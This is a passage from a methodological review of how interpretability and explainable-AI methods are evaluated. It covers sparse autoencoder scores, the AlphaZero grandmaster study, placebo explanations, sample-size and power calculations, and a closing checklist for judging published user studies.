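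The interpretability score was more consistent when Chanin ran it five times on the same autoencoder, averaging 0.839 and varying so little that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be reliable. It was much less useful for choosing between similar designs. Chanin trained four versions that differed in one setting, three times each, and most measures, including this one, varied more between training runs of the same version than between versions. Repeatability also doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. Chanin could check some of the other measures against artificial data with known features, but not this one, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

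*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies in October 2026 and argues that researchers need separate evidence for each claim they make about a feature. A description can predict when a feature is active even if the model doesn't use the feature, and a feature can be useful in a classifier without explaining how the original model works.

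Their survey includes a comparison of ways to make a model answer in a chosen language. Steering with a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3, while a simpler method, which uses the average difference between activations for different languages, scored 84.5. The two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap. But the comparison still illustrates how a feature can have the effect its description predicts and be a poor choice for the task.

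### Teaching chess grandmasters

Tools that read a model's internals might also help people learn from the model. Chess is a good test because AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to find chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations and teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

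Before showing the concepts to anyone, the researchers kept only those they could teach to another AI agent, which suggested that the concepts were learnable. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games to pick out concepts that people did not already use. The grandmasters then had a fixed amount of time to study example positions for each concept. All four performed better afterwards than at the start.

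This is one of the few tests in which experts used something extracted from a model's internals to do a real task better. But it had only four players, and it used the same before-and-after design that caused trouble in the simulation tests. If each player had an even chance of doing better the second time for unrelated reasons, all four would improve one time in 16. The true chance may be higher, because players warm up and get used to the type of problem.

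The players may also have learned from AlphaZero without learning the concepts. Grandmasters improve by studying stronger players' games, so any set of good AlphaZero positions might have taught them as much. To test this, the experimenters would need a second group of grandmasters who spent the same time studying AlphaZero positions chosen without regard to the concepts. If the first group improved more, the difference would be due to the concepts.

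## Planning participants, controls and sample size

The chess experiment had only four players, but most work on explainable AI involves no people at all. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how rare human tests are in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of academic papers, for words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" near "AI" or "machine learning". They found 18,254 papers and preprints, of which only 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They removed 16 that were off topic and read the other 237, of which 128 had tested a method with people.

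Of the 18,254 papers, 128 (0.7%) tested their methods with people. These made up 54% of the 237 papers whose abstracts suggested some human involvement (the survey also gives this share as 56%, but 128/237 is 54%). Some of the rest had only compared their method with human-labelled data, and others argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test.

The 0.7% figure is probably too low. The second search looked for words like "experiment", "test" and "evaluation" after "human" or "user", but not for "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) found 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to mid-2022 alone. The 18,254 papers also include some that were never meant to help people. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise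 the rate only to 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested explanations with users. Human tests are clearly uncommon, but "under 1%" is not a precise measurement.

### Who takes part

Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, are the easiest people to recruit, but they may not use explanations as professionals would. A crowdworker who is rushing might ignore an explanation that a doctor would read, or accept advice that a doctor would check. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). But they compared different experiments, so differences in the tasks or the AI systems could explain the result.

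The choice of participants may also explain some disagreements about over-reliance, where people defer too much to AI. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that only 12 of 41 papers tested the domain experts the systems were meant for. Five of the studies that found over-reliance used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave experts tasks unlike their own work. When experts did realistic tasks, three studies found much weaker evidence of over-reliance and four found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that the other participants had little reason to think hard. But many of the studies that found over-reliance also asked people to predict the future, which is harder, so we can't separate the effect of the participants from that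 of the task.

Studies that test both experts and non-experts often give each group a different task, so a difference in results could come from the people or from the task. For example, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested dermatology staff on skin disease and 104 other people, mostly university staff and students, on blackjack. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) compared experts and novices who worked with AI agents. The experts' average score for understanding the work was 51%, more than twice the novices' average, but three of the eight experts scored zero. The study did not test explanation methods, but it shows that an average over a few experts can be misleading.

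To find out whether explanations help experts more than crowdworkers, an experimenter has to give both groups the same cases, with and without explanations, and compare the two gains. Detecting a difference of 5 points between two gains takes about four times as many people as detecting a single gain of 5 points, because each gain has its own random error, which doubles the number of people needed per group, and there are twice as many groups.

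It is cheaper to recruit only the people the claim is about. Crowdworkers are suitable for a claim about the general public, but not for one about doctors. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who judged predictions of breast cancer. Researchers can also limit their claims to the people they tested, but 150 of the 220 papers that Peters and Carman reviewed drew conclusions about "people" or "users" in general.

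### Placebo explanations

An explanation can change people's answers just by being on the screen, for example by making the AI look more trustworthy. Comparing it with no explanation therefore doesn't show whether its content mattered. Comparing it with a placebo explanation, which looks real but contains no useful information, helps isolate the effect of the content.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a placebo-controlled experiment with 796 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker saw ten pairs of bar charts explaining how two models priced an Airbnb rental, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The New York model was always the right answer because the researchers measured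 accuracy on New York listings. The charts showed SHAP scores, the weights of a ridge or lasso linear regression, or random numbers as the placebo. Half of the workers saw models with 19 features, and the other half saw models with eight additional features that had sparse data.

| Chart | Correct, complete data | Correct, sparse data | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
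| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

On the sparse data, people with SHAP charts scored almost 20 points above guessing, but only 9 points above the placebo group, whose charts showed random numbers. Dinu and colleagues suggest that the placebo group picked whichever model had the smaller displayed error for that listing, although they had been told not to rely on this. That rule gives the right answer on five of the ten pairs with complete data and six of the ten with sparse data, which closely matches the placebo group's results. Without the placebo, the researchers might have credited SHAP with information that people got from elsewhere on the screen.

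Placebo explanations can also improve people's decisions. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Any highlighting may have made people follow the AI more, which improves accuracy when the AI is much better at the task than they are.

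However, random numbers may mislead people who believe them, so they are not a neutral placebo. Shymanski, Brue and Sen used empty sentences instead in *Beyond Satisfaction* (December 2025). In their study, 189 people chose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming their state pension to receive the most money over their lives. Participants practised on ten cases and learned the best age after each. One group also got an explanation with content, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another got a placebo, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", and a third got no explanation. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

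People who had seen real explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group with no explanation. The advantage over the placebo was significant (p = .0025), but the advantage over no explanation was not (p = .073). A researcher with only a placebo group would have been too confident that the explanations helped, so it is safer to include both controls. The researchers also compared participants' bonuses, which shrank with each year of error and reached zero at four years. By that measure, real explanations were significantly better than both alternatives. Because the result can depend on which outcome is measured, experimenters should choose the main outcome before they see the data.

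### What satisfaction scores can show

In the pension study, people were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether it gave real or placebo explanations. People who did better on the task tended to rate the explanations as more helpful (a correlation of −0.32 with error), but these ratings did not differ significantly between real and placebo explanations. People who find the task easy may attribute that to the explanations.

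An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (November 2025), found a similar pattern in chess. Online workers solved puzzles with an agent that recommended moves. Some saw real explanations, such as that a move "forks the king and rook with your pawn". Others saw placebo explanations, such as that the move was "the most advantageous", or no explanations. On later puzzles without help, the real-explanation group scored significantly higher than the placebo group, but not significantly higher than the no-explanation group. Satisfaction and perceived helpfulness did not differ significantly between groups.

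Only about 30 people per group answered the survey in the chess study, which is too few to support Shymanski and colleagues' conclusion that people found both kinds of explanation equally satisfying. With groups that small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The pension study used a better method, an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences larger than a chosen margin. For satisfaction with the agent, the test ruled out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale.

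The equivalence margin has to be smaller than any difference that would matter. In the pension study, the researchers also declared placebo explanations and no explanation equivalent, using a margin of 0.5 years of error. But real explanations had reduced error by only 0.35 years compared with no explanation, so the researchers would have treated even a larger effect than that as negligible.

In the chess study, the researchers dropped 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. If good explanations help people finish, these exclusions remove some of the benefit from the comparison. It is safer to exclude people for things that explanations can't affect, such as failing an attention check before the experiment begins.

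Ratings are still the right measure for some claims, such as that people find a display confusing or annoying, or would rather not use it. These reactions matter because a helpful tool won't do much good if nobody wants to open it. But ratings can't show that people have learned anything, as Hase and Bansal also found.

### How many people

Of the 126 quantitative studies that Peters and Carman reviewed, 111 reported no power analysis, the calculation of how many participants a study needs. Samples are often small. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) assigned five novices and five experts to each of two conditions.

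Suppose people predict a model correctly 70% of the time without explanations, and a rise to 75% would be worth having. An experimenter wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real. If every response were independent, each group would need:

responses = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. If each person answers 32 items, 39 people per group would seem to be enough.

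But responses from the same person are not independent. Some people are good at the task and get most items right, so the thirty-second answer from one person adds less information than a first answer from someone new. The design effect measures how many more responses this makes necessary:

design effect = 1 + (items per person − 1) × within-person correlation

With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 31 × 0.05 = 2.55, so each group needs 1,250 × 2.55 / 32, or about 100 people.

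With 39 people per group, a correct analysis would have about a 42% chance of detecting the gain, instead of 80%. An analysis that treated all responses as independent, even those from the same person, would find a significant effect for useless explanations about 22% of the time, instead of 5%. Cau and Spano avoided this error by using statistical models that account for repeated answers from each person. They also set their sample size of 286 people in advance.

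Giving each person more items doesn't remove the need for more people. Even with unlimited items, the experiment would need about 63 people per group (1,250 × 0.05). The correlation is a guess until a pilot provides an estimate, and a correlation of 0.10 would raise the requirement from 100 people per group to 160.

A pilot is less useful for estimating the gain, because a small one can easily give a figure that is too large or too small. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a framework for running user studies, used its own results to calculate that a comparison of six conditions would need 154 participants for one dataset and 22,395 for another. It makes more sense to plan for the smallest gain that would matter in practice.

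### How many items

A sample of 100 people makes the result reliable for the 32 items in the experiment, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about inputs they didn't test. Explanations may help a lot on some items and mislead people on others. In the Airbnb experiment, Dinu and colleagues found that differences between items mattered more than differences between people, and more than nearly all the other factors they measured.

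Suppose the average gain over all possible items is 5 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points across items. With 32 randomly chosen items, the standard error from the choice of items alone is 15/√32, or about 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for new items would extend at least 5 points either way, even with a million participants. With only eight items, the number of beer reviews the AI got wrong in Bansal and colleagues' study, it would extend at least 10 points either way.

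An experimenter can easily reduce this error by drawing a different random set of items for each person from a large pool. The analysis should then allow people to differ in ability, items to differ in difficulty, and the effect of the explanation to differ between items.

### When a study finds no difference

Suppose a smaller version of the same experiment has 20 people per group and 32 items per person, and both groups score 70%. After allowing for the design effect, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −8 to +8 points. The result is consistent with no benefit, with the 5-point gain the experimenter hoped for, and with a 5-point loss, so it would be a mistake to report that "explanations did not help".

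A significant result from the same study would also be misleading. A measured gain would have to be about 8 points or more to reach significance, so if the true gain is 5 points, any significant gain would overstate it by about 3 points or more.

To show that explanations make no important difference, an experimenter can use an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. If there is truly no difference, about 115 people per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out both a gain and a loss of that size.

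### A task with a best answer

Even a large experiment can be hard to interpret if participants don't know what counts as a good decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if those people had enough information to work out the best response. In their example, people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed, and an AI predicts whether it will be. The payoffs might be:

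| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

If *q* is the probability of a delay, booking is worth 0.5 − 1.5*q* on average and not booking is worth −0.5 + 1.3*q*. Booking is better when *q* is below about 36%. The cut-off would be 50% if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, so someone who sees a 40% risk of delay should book in that case but not under the payoffs in the table. Researchers who don't tell participants the payoffs can't distinguish a bad decision from a different guess about the payoffs.

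Participants also need a way to work out *q*. Knowing that the AI is right 80% of the time is not enough if its errors are more common when it predicts a delay. Researchers could tell participants how often each kind of prediction is right, or show them the AI's predictions for past flights alongside the actual outcomes.

Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The standard was relevant to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of these gave participants enough information in at least one condition. A common problem was that researchers told participants the AI's accuracy on test data and then showed them cases where its accuracy was different. Experimenters who add AI mistakes to a study therefore need to tell participants, as Hase and Bansal did.

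A study that fails this standard can still show whether explanations help. If the researchers assigned people at random and those with explanations were right more often, the explanations caused the improvement. But the study can't show that the other group decided badly given what they knew. The argument therefore weakens claims about over-reliance more than claims that one display worked better than another.

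Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* (2025) takes an opposing view of such experiments, arguing that simplified laboratory tasks can exaggerate people's biases because experts may use different strategies when the stakes are real. Hullman and colleagues accept that generalising from an experiment to the world is "a leap of faith", but argue that leaving the task vague doesn't make it more realistic, since participants who are given no goal don't automatically bring their real ones into the laboratory.

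That seems right for crowdworkers, but it is less convincing for a doctor who has spent years weighing missed cancers against unnecessary biopsies and might have to set that judgement aside to follow an invented payoff. Hullman and colleagues suggest first finding out what people value in the real setting, then using those values as the payoffs.

A more realistic experiment can also change the result. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) repeated an earlier fraud-detection study under conditions closer to real use. It reached very different conclusions and found no evidence that explanations added value.

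### A checklist for judging a published study

1. Does the outcome match the claim? Satisfaction scores don't show learning, and predicting a model well doesn't show better decisions.
2. Do the participants resemble the people the claim is about? Look for their training and years of experience, not just how expert they say they are.
3. What did the comparison group see? In a decision experiment, it should have had the AI's advice and confidence. A placebo group is a useful addition.
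4. Could participants have found the answer without understanding the model, from their own knowledge, from practice or from something else on the screen?
5. How many people were in each group? Thousands of responses from 20 people are still evidence about 20 people, and the analysis should allow for that.
6. How many different items did the study use, and on how many of them was the AI wrong?
7. Did the researchers choose the main outcome, the sample size and the exclusion rules in advance? If they made many comparisons, did they correct for the number?
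8. If the study found no significant difference, does the confidence interval rule out a gain large enough to matter?
9. If the authors say that people relied on the AI too much or decided badly, did participants know the payoffs and have enough information to do better?
10. If explanations did help, was the gain worth the time people spent reading them?
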